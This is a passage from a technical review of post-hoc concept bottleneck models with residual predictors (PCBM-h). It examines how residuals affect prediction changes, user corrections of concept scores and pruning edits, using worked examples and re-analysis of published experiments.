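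They also make the stronger claim that every changed prediction fixes a mistake. On CIFAR-100, the PCBM gets 52% of images right and the hybrid 68%. If every change were a fix, the plotted numbers of changes and fixes would both have to be 1,600 out of 10,000 test images, and the hybrid would have to repeat the PCBM's exact wrong answer on all 3,200 images it still gets wrong. This is very hard to believe, because the residual shifts the logits of all 100 classes. Elsewhere, the same appendix says that the changes happen "mostly" when the PCBM is likely to be mistaken, which is much more plausible.

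The claim fails when the test images differ from the training images. In the earlier keyboard test, the hybrid was 22 points less accurate than the PCBM. The test used 50 photographs, so the residual must have turned at least 11 correct predictions into wrong ones. The appendix analyses CIFAR images rather than these photographs, but the keyboard result still rules out a general rule that the residual only corrects mistakes.

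The accuracies of the two models limit how many predictions the residual can change. On CIFAR-100, accuracy is 52% without the residual and 68% with it, so the predictions must differ on at least 16% of images. Both models must be right, and therefore agree, on at least 52% + 68% − 100% = 20% of images, so at most 80% of predictions can change.

| Task | Concept bank | Fewest predictions changed | Most predictions changed |
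|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRODEN | 9.4% | 35.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | CLIP text | 4.1% | 29.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | BRODEN | 16.0% | 80.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | CLIP text | 9.1% | 70.9% |
| CUB | 112 bird attributes | 2.2% | 80.2% |

The limits are informative for CIFAR-10, where the two models must agree on between 64.8% and 90.6% of images with the BRODEN bank. They are almost useless for CUB, because a gain of 2.2 points could mean that the residual rarely changes a prediction, or that it fixes many and spoils nearly as many. The skin-lesion and COCO-Stuff results give no such limits because they are ranking scores, not accuracies.

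These limits apply to dropping the residual but not exactly to SIS, because a PCBM with the average residual added may differ in accuracy from the plain PCBM.

The link with confidence is weaker evidence than it appears. Suppose the residual adds 0.5 to the logit of every image in a two-class task. A probability of 0.50 rises to 0.62, while one of 0.95 rises only to 0.97, a change about six times smaller. Confident predictions also have larger margins, so the same change in logit is less likely to reverse them. Even a residual that added random noise would mostly change the uncertain predictions.

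There is reason to expect the residual to contribute more on images that the PCBM gets wrong or is unsure about, since it learns mostly from those images. But a linear residual has no mechanism that turns it off when the PCBM is confident. To find out whether it contributes less in those cases, Yuksekgonul and colleagues would have needed to plot its contribution to the margin against the PCBM's confidence. Probabilities and changed classes don't isolate that contribution, because they also depend on the size of the PCBM's margin.

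### What jointly trained models suggest

Debot and Marra measured SIS on five kinds of concept model with a side-channel, using celebrity photographs and pairs of handwritten digits that the model has to add. Models trained only for accuracy had low SIS because nothing in their training penalized using the side-channel. This was true even of models with flexible classifiers on the digit task, where the concepts identify the digits and the side-channel is unnecessary.

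Debot and Marra's linear model on the celebrity photographs is the closest of the five to PCBM-h, and it also had a low SIS. They describe PCBM-h in an appendix but did not run it, and the two models differ enough to matter. They trained both parts of their linear model together, whereas the concept part of a PCBM-h is already a complete classifier. On CIFAR-10, that classifier is accurate enough that it must agree substantially with the hybrid.

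That guarantee comes from the PCBM's accuracy, though, and fitting the concepts first doesn't provide it when the PCBM is poor. Debot and Marra tried a variant of Shang and colleagues' design that gives the concept part similar protection, but it barely raised SIS, so the order of fitting may not keep reliance on the residual low in PCBM-h either. Schmalwasser and colleagues' newer metrics don't settle this because they test whether concept scores are faithful, not how much a residual contributes.

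SIS can also be low when no concepts are missing. Suppose the label is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. The concepts determine the label completely, but no weighted sum of them can compute it. A side-channel can solve the problem by supplying units for "first but not second" and "second but not first". Debot and Marra saw the same effect on the digit task, where linear models either relied completely on the side-channel or were very inaccurate. A PCBM-h residual could also supply such combinations if the backbone's embedding already contains them. Adding more individual named concepts might then do little to reduce the residual's share of the prediction.

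Espinosa Zarlenga found a more favourable result for hybrids by comparing weights instead of changed predictions. He trained a joint hybrid on the bird photographs with only 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed units, then compared its five largest weights for each species with those of a bottleneck designed to avoid leakage. The two lists shared 2.01 entries on average. Adding a loss that rewards correct answers when the model receives the true concepts raised this to 4.31, close to the 4.45 shared by two leak-free bottlenecks trained from different random starts. The hybrid was also more accurate, at 73.3% against the bottleneck's 47.6%.

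Even when the right concepts top the list, the other 500 units can contribute a lot, because many small weights can add up to a large share of the logit. The accuracy gain of almost 26 points shows that they do. Comparing displayed concept weights would be uninformative for PCBM-h, because the hybrid's top five concepts are the PCBM's top five by construction. A developer could run a real test on an existing model, without retraining, by comparing the PCBM's weights with the hybrid's effective weights.

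## What happens when a user corrects a concept on one input?

Correcting a concept score in a PCBM-h changes the class logits by exactly as much as it would in the plain PCBM, because the residual predictor still uses the original embedding and its output doesn't change. The effect on the predicted class can differ, since the residual changes the margin that the correction has to overcome. The correction also doesn't remove any evidence for the mistaken concept that the residual predictor gets from the embedding.

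### The same change against a different margin

If a user changes concept *i*'s score from *s* to *s*′, and *w*ₖᵢ is that concept's weight for class *k*, then

change in the logit of class *k* = *w*ₖᵢ (*s*′ − *s*).

The residual's output is the same before and after, so it cancels out.

Suppose glare on a photograph gives a lesion a veil score of 2.0. A dermatologist sees no veil and lowers the score to 0.5. If the veil's weight for "malignant" is 0.8, the malignant logit falls by 1.2. In a PCBM where that logit was 0.6, it drops to −0.6 and the prediction changes to benign. In a hybrid whose residual adds 1.0 for this lesion, the logit drops from 1.6 to 0.4 and the prediction stays malignant. If the residual instead subtracted 0.5, the logit would start at 0.1, and a far smaller correction would change the prediction to benign.

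Staying at "malignant" is reasonable if the residual's 1.0 comes from a real sign that the concept bank lacks. If it comes from the same glare that raised the veil score, the dermatologist has corrected only one of the two errors the glare caused. The dermatologist can't tell which case applies from the displayed concept weights, because they are the same in both.

Other concept scores can also retain the error the user corrected. A PCBM computes each score separately from the embedding, so lowering "dog" leaves "animal" unchanged, even if the same misread patch of the photograph raised both. The plain PCBM has this problem too, so the residual does not cause it.

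### Which value should the user set?

The 0.5 in the example had to be chosen somehow, because a PCBM's concept scores are positions along a direction, not probabilities, and no score, not even zero, means that the concept is "absent" or "present".

Koh and colleagues had the same difficulty with bottlenecks that output logits, and used the 5th percentile of the training scores for an absent concept and the 95th for a present one. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) notes that post-hoc models have no direct mechanism for corrections and applies the same percentiles to both the PCBM and its hybrid.

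This rule works badly for rare concepts. If only 2% of lesions have a veil, even with a perfect scorer the 95th percentile is the score of a lesion without one. The rule can also change a score that was already right. A lesion with an obvious veil might score 2.5 when the 95th percentile is 1.8, so a dermatologist who confirms the veil would lower the malignant logit by 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. A developer with concept-labelled images could use the median score of images that have the concept, which would solve the first problem but not the second.

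### Correction curves with and without a residual

In *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024) tested corrections on a hybrid built in the PCBM-h order, with a linear residual predictor fitted last. Their concept layer outputs probabilities, so they could set a corrected concept to 0 or 1. They replaced random subsets of the predicted concepts with the true values and plotted performance against the number replaced. They repeated this with ten random seeds on four datasets.

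| Dataset | Inputs | Concepts | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 50,000 rows of 1,500 numbers | 30 known, 90 hidden | A yes-or-no label |
| AwA2 | 37,322 animal photographs | 85 attributes | 50 species |
| CheXpert | 49,408 chest X-rays | 13 labels from radiology reports | Whether there is any finding |
| MIMIC-CXR | 54,276 chest X-rays | The same 13 labels | Whether there is any finding |

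The hybrid performed slightly better than the plain post-hoc model on average, and the residual had no significant effect on the steepness of the curves. Laguna and colleagues expected this. The formula above shows why, since the correction changes a given image's logits by the same amount in both models. The result still wasn't guaranteed, because they measured how well the models rank inputs, and a residual that shifts each input's logits by a different amount can change the ranking.

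Laguna and colleagues picked experiments in which corrections worked poorly on the plain post-hoc model. On the synthetic data, where most of the relevant concepts are hidden, corrections made that model worse. On the X-rays, they helped slightly, had no effect or made it worse. These three datasets show that adding a residual doesn't make poor corrections effective, but they are a weak test of whether it makes effective corrections worse, because there was little benefit to lose. AwA2 is more informative on that point, because elsewhere in the paper the plain post-hoc model responds well to corrections on that dataset.

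Laguna and colleagues suggest that leakage may explain the harm on the synthetic data. A predicted probability of 0.7 can carry information about hidden concepts, and overwriting it with 1 deletes that information. A residual predictor has access to the same information in the embedding, but the developer fitted it to add to what the predicted scores already supplied, so it doesn't replace what is lost when the user overwrites a score.

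### Editing the embedding so that both paths change

Laguna and colleagues' own method leaves the concept scores alone and changes the embedding. They first train a probe *q* to predict the concepts from the embedding *z*. When a user supplies corrected concepts *c*′, they search for a new embedding *z*′ that minimises

λ *L*(*q*(*z*′), *c*′) + *d*(*z*, *z*′).

The first term is small when the probe's predictions from *z*′ match the corrected concepts, and the second is small when *z*′ is close to the original embedding. The setting λ balances the two. The rest of the network then computes its prediction from *z*′.

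In a PCBM-h, such an edit would feed into both the concept path and the residual path, because both would be computed from *z*′. If the scores are linear and the concept vectors are independent, the smallest edit that changes only one score changes each logit by the change in that score times the *effective* concept weight. Overwriting the score directly multiplies the change by only the displayed weight.

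The two hybrids in the earlier two-number example show that overwriting a concept score and editing the embedding can change the malignant logit by different amounts, or even in opposite directions. One hybrid has a displayed weight of 1.5 and an effective weight of 2. If a user lowers the concept score by 2, overwriting it lowers the logit by 3, and editing the embedding lowers it by 4. The other hybrid has a displayed weight of −3 and an effective weight of 1, so the same correction raises the logit by 6 if the user overwrites the score, but lowers it by 2 if the user edits the embedding.

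The edit doesn't remove every trace of the mistake, because the smallest change to the embedding lies in the span of the concept directions and leaves the part orthogonal to them unchanged. If the glare also affected that part, the residual predictor will still respond to it.

Laguna and colleagues tested edits to the embeddings of ordinary networks, not PCBM-h. The edits improved predictions on the synthetic data and AwA2 but not on the chest X-rays. They then retrained the layers after the embedding to predict correctly from edited embeddings. After that, corrections helped on the X-rays too, and the network did better than a standard concept bottleneck.

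The method is sensitive to its settings. On the synthetic data, raising λ from 0.2 to 0.4 pushed many edited embeddings outside the region where the original ones lay. On AwA2, corrections slightly reduced an untuned network's performance when distance was measured by angle instead of in a straight line. A residual predictor fitted only on real embeddings could also give unreliable outputs on edited ones.

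### When a true correction makes the prediction worse

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a residual can carry extra information outside the concepts without interfering with corrections, and he proposes two conditions for this. Let *Y* be the label, *X* the input, *C* the true concepts, *Ĉ* the model's concept values and *R* the residual information. *I* again measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and the subscript −*i* means "all concepts except *i*".

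- **Sufficiency:** *I*(*Y*; *R* | *C*) ≈ *I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*). The residual contains everything that the input reveals about the label beyond the concepts.
- **Localisation:** *I*(*Y*; *Ĉ*ᵢ | *R*, *Ĉ*₋ᵢ) ≈ *I*(*Y*; *C*ᵢ | *C*₋ᵢ). The value that a correction overwrites adds as much information about the label as the true concept would.

If *R* is the embedding that the residual predictor takes as input, PCBM-h does well on the first condition and badly on the second. It does well on the first because the embedding contains all the information that any classifier on that backbone could use. But the concept scores are computed from the embedding, so they add no information once the embedding is known. The left side of the localisation condition is therefore zero, and the condition fails for every concept that carries its own information about the label. The result is less extreme if *R* is the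 residual predictor's output, because the output keeps only part of the embedding's information.

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the two conditions alone can't make a model correctable, since the classifier also has to use the concepts. To encourage this, he adds a loss that rewards correct answers when the model receives all the true concepts. In his bird experiments, large joint hybrids barely responded to corrections without this loss, but with it their accuracy rose as he corrected more concepts.

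Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* that a correction can do unlimited damage even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as desired. Their proof uses a named concept *C* and a hidden concept *U*, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. For example, the label can be *C* + 10*U*. The residual records only whether the *predicted* concept differs from *U*, and the classifier infers *U* from the residual and the predicted concept.

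Suppose both concepts are 1, so the label is 11, but the model predicts 0 for the named concept. The residual records "different", so the classifier computes *U* as 1 and predicts 10, which is off by 1. If a user then corrects the named concept to 1, the residual still records "different", so the classifier computes *U* as 0 and predicts 1, which is off by 10. If the model gets the named concept wrong 1% of the time, correcting it raises the average squared error from 0.01 to 1. Replacing the 10 with a larger number can make this increase arbitrarily large.

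A PCBM-h can't fail in this way because it adds its two parts, so changing a concept score can't change the meaning of the residual. But it can fail in a simpler way, because the residual predictor learns from the PCBM's mistakes, some of which come from wrong concept scores.

For example, a dermatologist might correct the veil score on a malignant lesion that has glare but no veil. Before the correction, the concept part gives a logit of 1.4, of which 1.2 comes from the falsely high veil score. The residual predictor learned during fitting to subtract 1.2 for glare, and it adds 0.6 for a sign missing from the concept bank. The total is 0.8, so the hybrid correctly predicts "malignant". The correction lowers the concept part to 0.2, but the residual stays at −0.6, so the total falls to −0.4 and the hybrid predicts "benign". The residual and the dermatologist have each removed the same veil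 error. In the plain PCBM, the correction would have lowered the logit from 1.4 to 0.2, and the prediction would have stayed right.

### Correcting some concepts but not others

Few users will check every concept on a list of 50 or more. Verghese and colleagues therefore distinguish between the harm of correcting every concept and the harm of correcting only some. They define harm as the increase in average loss after the corrections, with the residual held fixed. Espinosa Zarlenga's loss covers only the case where the user corrects every concept, so Verghese and colleagues add a penalty for partial corrections. During training, they correct a random set of concepts, then correct one more, and penalise the model if that last correction raises its loss.

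They tested this on the bird photographs with 80 different sets of 50 concepts, correcting the concepts in 512 random orders. Without either addition to the training, correcting all 50 concepts increased the average loss by 0.0198. With Espinosa Zarlenga's loss, full correction reduced the average loss by 0.0019, but 91.2% of the orders still passed through a harmful stage. Adding the new penalty lowered that share to 51.4% and reduced the worst partial harm, averaged over the concept sets, from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy before any corrections stayed at about 78% throughout.

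The problem was smaller than the percentages suggest, because Verghese and colleagues counted a stage as harmful if the average loss rose by more than 0.00000001. A rise of 0.0054 means that the geometric mean of the model's probability for the right species fell by about half a percent of its value. These are averages over all the test images, though, so a correction that barely changes the average could still make predictions much worse for a few images.

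This model is among the closest in structure to PCBM-h of the joint hybrids discussed here. It uses a frozen CLIP backbone, reads the concepts and a 32-number residual from the embedding with linear layers, and combines them with a linear classifier. The classifier therefore adds the contributions of the concepts and the residual, as in PCBM-h, so the result confirms that partial corrections can do harm even without the interaction used in the proof. The size of the harm may differ in PCBM-h, because Verghese and colleagues trained the concept and residual parts together. PCBM-h has neither of the two protective losses, but its concept weights have never adapted to a residual.

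Harm also increased when the 50 concepts left more of the label unexplained, which is the situation PCBM-h is meant for.

### A residual that responds to corrections

*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* takes a different approach and updates the residual whenever a user corrects a concept. For each input, the model predicts an average value for every concept and residual unit, together with a covariance matrix that describes how they vary together. If μ_c and μ_r are the predicted averages and *z*_c is the vector of corrected concept values, the residual's new average is

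μ_r + Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ (*z*_c − μ_c),

where Σ_cc holds the covariances among the concepts and Σ_rc those between residual units and concepts. With one concept of variance 1 and one residual unit whose covariance with it is 0.5, raising the concept by 2 raises the residual unit by 1.

The experiments used full and reduced concept sets for birds (CUB) and animals (AwA2). The table gives percent accuracy before any corrections. The model without a residual is an earlier one that also learns covariances, but only among concepts.

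| Dataset | Concepts | Without residual | With residual | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 112 | 71.3 | 71.8 | 68.6 |
| CUB | 22 | 49.0 | 68.2 | 64.8 |
| AwA2 | 85 | 91.9 | 92.8 | 92.9 |
| AwA2 | 9 | 68.4 | 91.8 | 92.5 |

The residual adds 19 points on CUB and 23 on AwA2 when concepts are missing, and the model still responds to corrections. On CUB with 22 concepts, correcting all of them raises accuracy from 68.2% to more than 90%. A linear classifier given only the 22 true concepts reaches 84.9%, so the corrected concepts and the residual must both contribute.

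It is less clear how much the covariance helps, because the model also trains with a version of Espinosa Zarlenga's loss. When the researchers removed that loss and enlarged the residual from 20 units to 500, accuracy hardly changed as they corrected more concepts, even though the model could still update its residual. A learned covariance is therefore not enough to make a model with a large residual correctable. The main experiments don't compare the model with an otherwise identical one whose residual is fixed, which would show what the updates add.

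A jointly trained model can become unresponsive to corrections by learning to give its concepts almost no weight. PCBM-h also has a large residual and no correction-aware loss, but it shouldn't fail in this way. It fits the concept weights before the residual, so the residual can't change how far a correction moves the logits. The predicted class may still rarely change if the residual creates large margins between classes.

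A developer could imitate the update by regressing the residual's output on the concept scores and shifting the residual whenever a score changes. However, this could remove too much evidence. For example, if veils tend to accompany large lesions, correcting a falsely detected veil would also remove some of the evidence from the lesion's size.

### Corrections on noisy images

Corrections are most useful when a model struggles with an image that a person can still read, such as a grainy X-ray. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that models with a bypass around the concepts respond poorly to corrections on such images. The unfamiliar image distorts the information in the bypass, and correcting the concepts doesn't remove the distortion, a problem they call *leakage poisoning*.

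PCBM-h adds the residual predictor's output to the concept part's logits. If a user corrects every concept, all the concept scores take preset values, so the concept part gives the same logits for a clean photograph and a noisy copy of it. A plain PCBM then makes the same prediction for both. PCBM-h may still make different predictions, because its residual predictor takes the image's embedding as input and noise can change that embedding.

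Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested a version of PCBM-h alongside other models. On clean images, its residual raised accuracy from 48.9% to 70.7% on CUB with 22 concepts, and from 75.8% to 89.6% on AwA2 with nine. They then corrupted up to 10% of the colour values in the test images and corrected random concepts. They argue that a corrected model should be at least as accurate as a classifier that sees only the corrected concepts and ignores the image. Their own model, MixCEM, was the only one designed to cope with missing concepts that usually met this standard. The hybrid, which was also designed for this, usually did not.

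MixCEM reduces the influence of each concept's residual when the model is unsure about that concept, because concept predictions tend to become less certain on unfamiliar images. PCBM-h has no such mechanism, and a developer would have to convert its scores into probabilities before adding one.

The experiment is an imperfect test of the original PCBM-h for two reasons. Its residual predictor had a hidden layer, so it wasn't linear. Its embedding also had only as many dimensions as there were concepts, 22 for the reduced bird task, compared with 1,024 in Yuksekgonul and colleagues' CLIP experiments. If the concept vectors were linearly independent, the concept scores already contained all the information in the embedding, and the residual was compensating for the limits of the sparse linear classifier rather than supplying missing information.

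The residual wasn't the only cause of poor results. In another test, each bird species appeared against one type of background in training and a different type in testing. Only MixCEM and one other model consistently stayed above the concepts-only standard as the researchers corrected more concepts. The plain PCBM, which has no residual, also fell short.

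## What happens when concept weights are edited for the whole model?

A weight edit changes the logits of a PCBM and its hybrid by the same amount, but the hybrid's residual predictor can still use the cue the developer wanted to remove. The practical effect of this is uncertain. In a controlled test by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, edits helped the hybrid less than the plain PCBM, but the difference could be due to chance, and in their user study the two models improved almost equally. Midavaine and colleagues could not reproduce the benefit of editing even for the plain PCBM.

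### Pruning, and pruning with rescaling

The simplest edit is pruning, which sets a concept's weight for one class to zero and leaves its weights for other classes unchanged. For example, pruning can set the weight of "dog" for the class "table" to zero.

Pruning a large weight can put the class at a disadvantage, because its logit now adds up less evidence than the logits of its competitors. Prune-and-normalise compensates by enlarging the class's remaining weights. If *P* is the set of pruned concepts and *Q* the set of remaining ones, each remaining weight becomes

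*w̃*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ (1 + ‖*w*_P‖₁ / ‖*w*_Q‖₁),

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. This keeps the class's total weight the same. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, pruning the first doubles the others to 0.6 and 0.4. Yuksekgonul and colleagues applied both edits only to positive weights.

Neither edit needs images or retraining. *Editing a Classifier by Rewriting Its Prediction Rules* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2021) instead describes changing a network's feature layers, for example so that it treats a "snowy road" as a "road". This changes the embedding, so it would also affect a residual predictor.

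### Removing "dog" from "table"

Suppose an embedding has three numbers, which represent "dog", "wood" and everything else. The first two are used directly as concept scores. The concept weights for "table" are 1.0 for "dog" and 0.3 for "wood", and the residual predictor's weights are (0.7, 0.1, 0.2). The model predicts "table" when the logit is positive.

A wooden table without a dog has the embedding (−1, 1, 0.5). The concepts contribute −1.0 + 0.3 = −0.7 to the logit, and the residual contributes −0.7 + 0.1 + 0.1 = −0.5. The logit is therefore −0.7 in the PCBM and −1.2 in the hybrid, so both models misclassify the table. Pruning "dog" adds 1.0 to each logit. The PCBM's rises to 0.3, which classifies the table correctly, but the hybrid's rises only to −0.2. To fix the hybrid, the developer also has to remove "dog" from the residual, which raises the logit to 0.5.

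An otherwise identical table with a dog has the embedding (1, 1, 0.5). Comparing the two tables shows how much each model still depends on the dog.

| Edit | PCBM, no dog | PCBM, dog | Hybrid, no dog | Hybrid, dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.7 | 1.3 | −1.2 | 2.2 |
| Prune "dog" | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Prune and normalise | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Prune "dog" and remove it from the residual | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

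Prune-and-normalise raises the weight of "wood" from 0.3 to 1.3, and the hybrid then classifies both tables correctly. But the dog still changes the "table" logit by 1.4, the same as after pruning alone. Accuracy on tables without dogs can therefore improve even though the model still relies on dogs. The higher weight on "wood" also has a drawback, because it raises the "table" logit for a wooden bench.

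Pruning helps here only because the table without a dog has a negative dog score. PCBM scores have no natural zero, so that table could instead score +0.2, and pruning would then lower its logit by 0.2. If a concept's score is positive on every image, pruning a positive weight lowers the class's logit on every image, so it can't increase the number of class members the model recognises.

The residual predictor can put weight on "dog" even when the concept classifier already does. One reason is the sparsity penalty, which stops a nonzero concept weight from growing even though a slightly larger weight would still reduce the loss. The residual predictor starts from that point, so if it minimises the same loss by plain gradient descent, its first steps add weight in the direction of "dog". These steps reinforce concept weights that the developer might want to prune, though later steps may undo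 this as the residual finds other useful features.

The sparsity penalty also affects how much pruning can remove. In the example, the hybrid's effective concept weight for "dog" is 1.0 + 0.7 = 1.7, and pruning removes 1.0 of it. A stronger penalty might have produced a displayed weight of 0.5. If the developer then trained the hybrid until it matched the linear probe, the effective weight would still be 1.7, with 1.2 of it in the residual, so pruning would remove less than a third. If the penalty had set the displayed weight to zero, pruning would remove nothing, although the hybrid would rely on dogs just as much.

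Pruning can also make a concept's effective weight negative. If the concept weight on "dog" were 1.0 and the residual had learned −0.4 to correct for it being too strong, the effective weight would be 0.6. Pruning the concept weight would leave −0.4, so a dog would count against "table".

Even in a plain PCBM, pruning one weight doesn't fully remove the shortcut. When dogs appear only with tables in training, the classifier may also learn a negative "dog" weight for the class "bed". If that weight is −0.5, a table image scores 0.5 higher for "bed" without a dog than with one, and pruning the "dog" weight for "table" doesn't change this. Yuksekgonul and colleagues write that a concept can be removed from a PCBM, but the edit they tested removes it from only one class.

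### The controlled test

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the edits on the same ten distribution shifts where the residual predictor had not improved average accuracy. The photographs came from MetaShift, which groups images by what appears alongside the main object, and the concept bank was BRODEN. In each shift, one of the five classes appeared alongside something different in testing than in training. Because the researchers had built each shortcut into the training data, they knew which concept to prune.

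For comparison, they fine-tuned each model on photographs from the test setting, which a developer may not have. The table gives the average accuracy gain over the unedited model, calculated from the ten published results.

| Model | Prune | Prune and normalise | Fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCBM | 0.019 | 0.093 | 0.202 |
| PCBM-h | 0.017 | 0.058 | 0.190 |

Prune-and-normalise achieved 46% of the gain from fine-tuning in the PCBM and 31% in the hybrid. Yuksekgonul and colleagues attribute the difference to information about the spurious concept that remains in the residual, as in the dog-and-table example.

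Some averages in the paper's summary table don't match the individual results. The table lists the hybrid's accuracy as 0.657 before editing and 0.861 after fine-tuning, but the ten individual results average 0.655 and 0.845. It also lists the PCBM's gain from pruning as 0.029 instead of 0.019. The backbone is also given as a ResNet50 in the main text but a ResNet18 in the appendix. These discrepancies don't affect the two prune-and-normalise gains, which match the individual results.

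The accuracies appear to cover only the class whose companion changed. Each is a multiple of 1/50, 1/39 or 1/36, as expected for a single class with about 50 test photographs. Accuracy over all five classes would normally change in much smaller steps. A higher score could therefore partly mean that the edited model predicts "table" more often, including for things that aren't tables.

This may also explain why fine-tuning did not always perform best. When tables appeared with books in training but with dogs in testing, prune-and-normalise raised the PCBM to 0.780 and fine-tuning raised it only to 0.720. If fine-tuning balanced all five classes, it would not have favoured tables.

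### Does the residual really blunt the edit?

The individual results give a less clear picture than the averages. The last column is the PCBM's gain minus the hybrid's.

| Class and companion (training → test) | PCBM, before → after | PCBM-h, before → after | Difference in gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed, dog → cat | 0.760 → 0.760 | 0.760 → 0.780 | −0.020 |
| Bed, cat → dog | 0.680 → 0.720 | 0.760 → 0.760 | +0.040 |
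| Table, dog → cat | 0.520 → 0.620 | 0.600 → 0.640 | +0.060 |
| Table, cat → dog | 0.660 → 0.740 | 0.540 → 0.640 | −0.020 |
| Table, books → dog | 0.600 → 0.780 | 0.660 → 0.760 | +0.080 |
| Table, books → cat | 0.620 → 0.800 | 0.760 → 0.820 | +0.120 |
| Car, dog → cat | 0.718 → 0.744 | 0.795 → 0.795 | +0.026 |
| Car, cat → dog | 0.620 → 0.840 | 0.640 → 0.740 | +0.120 |
| Cow, dog → cat | 0.778 → 0.778 | 0.639 → 0.639 | 0.000 |
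| Keyboard, dog → cat | 0.620 → 0.720 | 0.400 → 0.560 | −0.060 |
| Mean | 0.658 → 0.750 | 0.655 → 0.713 | +0.035 |

The PCBM gained more in six scenarios, the hybrid gained more in three, and neither gained anything with cows. The average difference of 0.035 amounts to less than two photographs out of 50. Its standard error is about 0.019, so *t* is about 1.8 and *p* about 0.11. If the residual made no difference to edits, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear in about one experiment in nine.

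That calculation treats the ten scenarios as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Four of them involve tables, and the two that start with books share a training set. If those two also share a trained model, the evidence is even weaker.

Nearly all of the gap comes from rescaling, which added 0.073 for the PCBM and 0.041 for the hybrid on top of the gains from pruning. Pruning alone helped them almost equally, by 0.019 and 0.017. If leftover dog information were the main problem, pruning alone should have helped the PCBM more than the hybrid, as it does in the worked example.

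Rescaling raises a given image's logit by the same amount in both models. It changes fewer predictions in the hybrid if more of the hybrid's mistakes are far from the decision boundary. Leftover dog information could cause this, but so could anything else that makes the hybrid's logits larger. The accuracies aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, but a developer could do so by measuring how much the hybrid's "table" logit differs between images of tables with and without dogs, before and after the edit.

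The keyboard scenario fits the usual interpretation poorly. The residual did the most harm there before editing, but the hybrid also gained the most from the edit. It still finished 16 points behind the PCBM.

### When users choose what to prune

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also asked 30 volunteer machine learning practitioners and researchers to edit models without knowing the shortcut. Each volunteer worked through nine MetaShift scenarios, this time with concepts from CLIP's text network. In each scenario, they saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class and chose which to remove. The instructions suggested that concepts unrelated to the class might be good candidates. The volunteers didn't see any accuracies until they had finished all nine scenarios.

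On average, they removed 3.65 concepts per scenario and took 34 seconds. Two other methods removed the same number of concepts from the same list, one at random and the other by a greedy search that used test accuracy to pick the most helpful concept to remove at each step. The table gives accuracy on the affected class, with the gain in brackets. The fine-tuned figure for PCBM-h is the average of the nine scenario results, because the 0.856 in the published summary doesn't match them.

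| Model | Unedited | Random | Users | Greedy search | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCBM | 0.620 | 0.604 (−0.016) | 0.719 (+0.099) | 0.740 (+0.120) | 0.824 (+0.204) |
| PCBM-h | 0.642 | 0.622 (−0.020) | 0.736 (+0.094) | 0.766 (+0.124) | 0.867 (+0.224) |

Each of the 30 volunteers improved accuracy on average across the scenarios, and eight improved it in every scenario. The choice of concepts mattered, since removing concepts at random made both models worse.

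The residual barely affected the gain from editing. The PCBM gained 0.006 more than the hybrid on average, with a standard error of about 0.009 across the nine scenarios. The edited hybrid was slightly more accurate than the edited PCBM, but it was less accurate in the controlled test.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also report accuracy over all five classes for this study. The plain PCBM rose from 0.803 to 0.822, a gain of 0.019. If the classes are equally large, the affected class makes up a fifth of the test set, so its own gain of 0.099 would raise overall accuracy by 0.020. The users' edits therefore helped that class with almost no loss of accuracy on the other four.

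Fine-tuning raised the PCBM's accuracy on the affected class by 0.204 but lowered its accuracy over all classes from 0.803 to 0.799. The volunteers' edits, which took about half a minute, produced a better classifier overall than fine-tuning on the test setting did, so fine-tuning is a poor upper limit for what an edit can achieve.

The richer concept bank may explain why the residual mattered less here. If the named concepts capture most of what the classifier needs, the residual has less to learn and may pick up less of the shortcut. A larger bank may also contain several names for the same cue, such as "dog", "canine" and "fur", so a user can remove more of that cue from the concept part. Pruning these concepts wouldn't remove anything already in the residual, because pruning a concept weight never changes the residual's weights.

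Chance could easily explain the difference between the two studies. The gap between the models was 0.035 in the first study and 0.006 in the second, a difference of 0.029 with a standard error of about 0.021. The studies also used different scenarios, and the volunteers removed several concepts each time instead of one.

It is also unclear whether the users' edits included rescaling. Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe them only as pruning. If so, the result agrees with the controlled test, where pruning alone also helped the two models almost equally. But this is hard to believe given typical concept scores. Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026), in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, note that an image's CLIP similarity to a concept typically lies between about 0.1 and 0.3. If the scores in the user study were also all positive, removing positive weights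 without rescaling could not have improved accuracy on the affected class. Either some scores were negative, or the remaining weights grew after each edit.

### The failed reproduction

Midavaine and colleagues repeated both experiments. On the controlled shifts, the plain PCBM's accuracy was 0.8637 before editing, 0.8639 after pruning (one more correct prediction in 5,000) and 0.8638 after prune-and-normalise.

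In their user study, editing did real damage.

| Edit | Accuracy of the PCBM | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.822 | |
| Chosen by users | 0.733 | −0.089 |
| Random | 0.741 | −0.081 |
| Greedy search | 0.747 | −0.075 |

Their users took about as long as the original volunteers, 36.6 seconds, but did slightly worse than random removal. The reported results are for the plain PCBM, so they don't show whether a residual makes edits less effective. They do raise doubt about whether editing helps a plain PCBM at all, and if it doesn't, there is no benefit for a residual to reduce.

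The accuracies probably cover all five classes, because 0.822 and 0.864 are much closer to the original study's 0.803 for all classes than to its 0.620 for the affected class. Averaging over five classes would make gains look smaller, but not by enough to explain the whole discrepancy. If accuracy on the other classes stayed the same, the original prune-and-normalise gain of 0.093 on one class would become about 0.019 over five, which is still far more than 0.0001.

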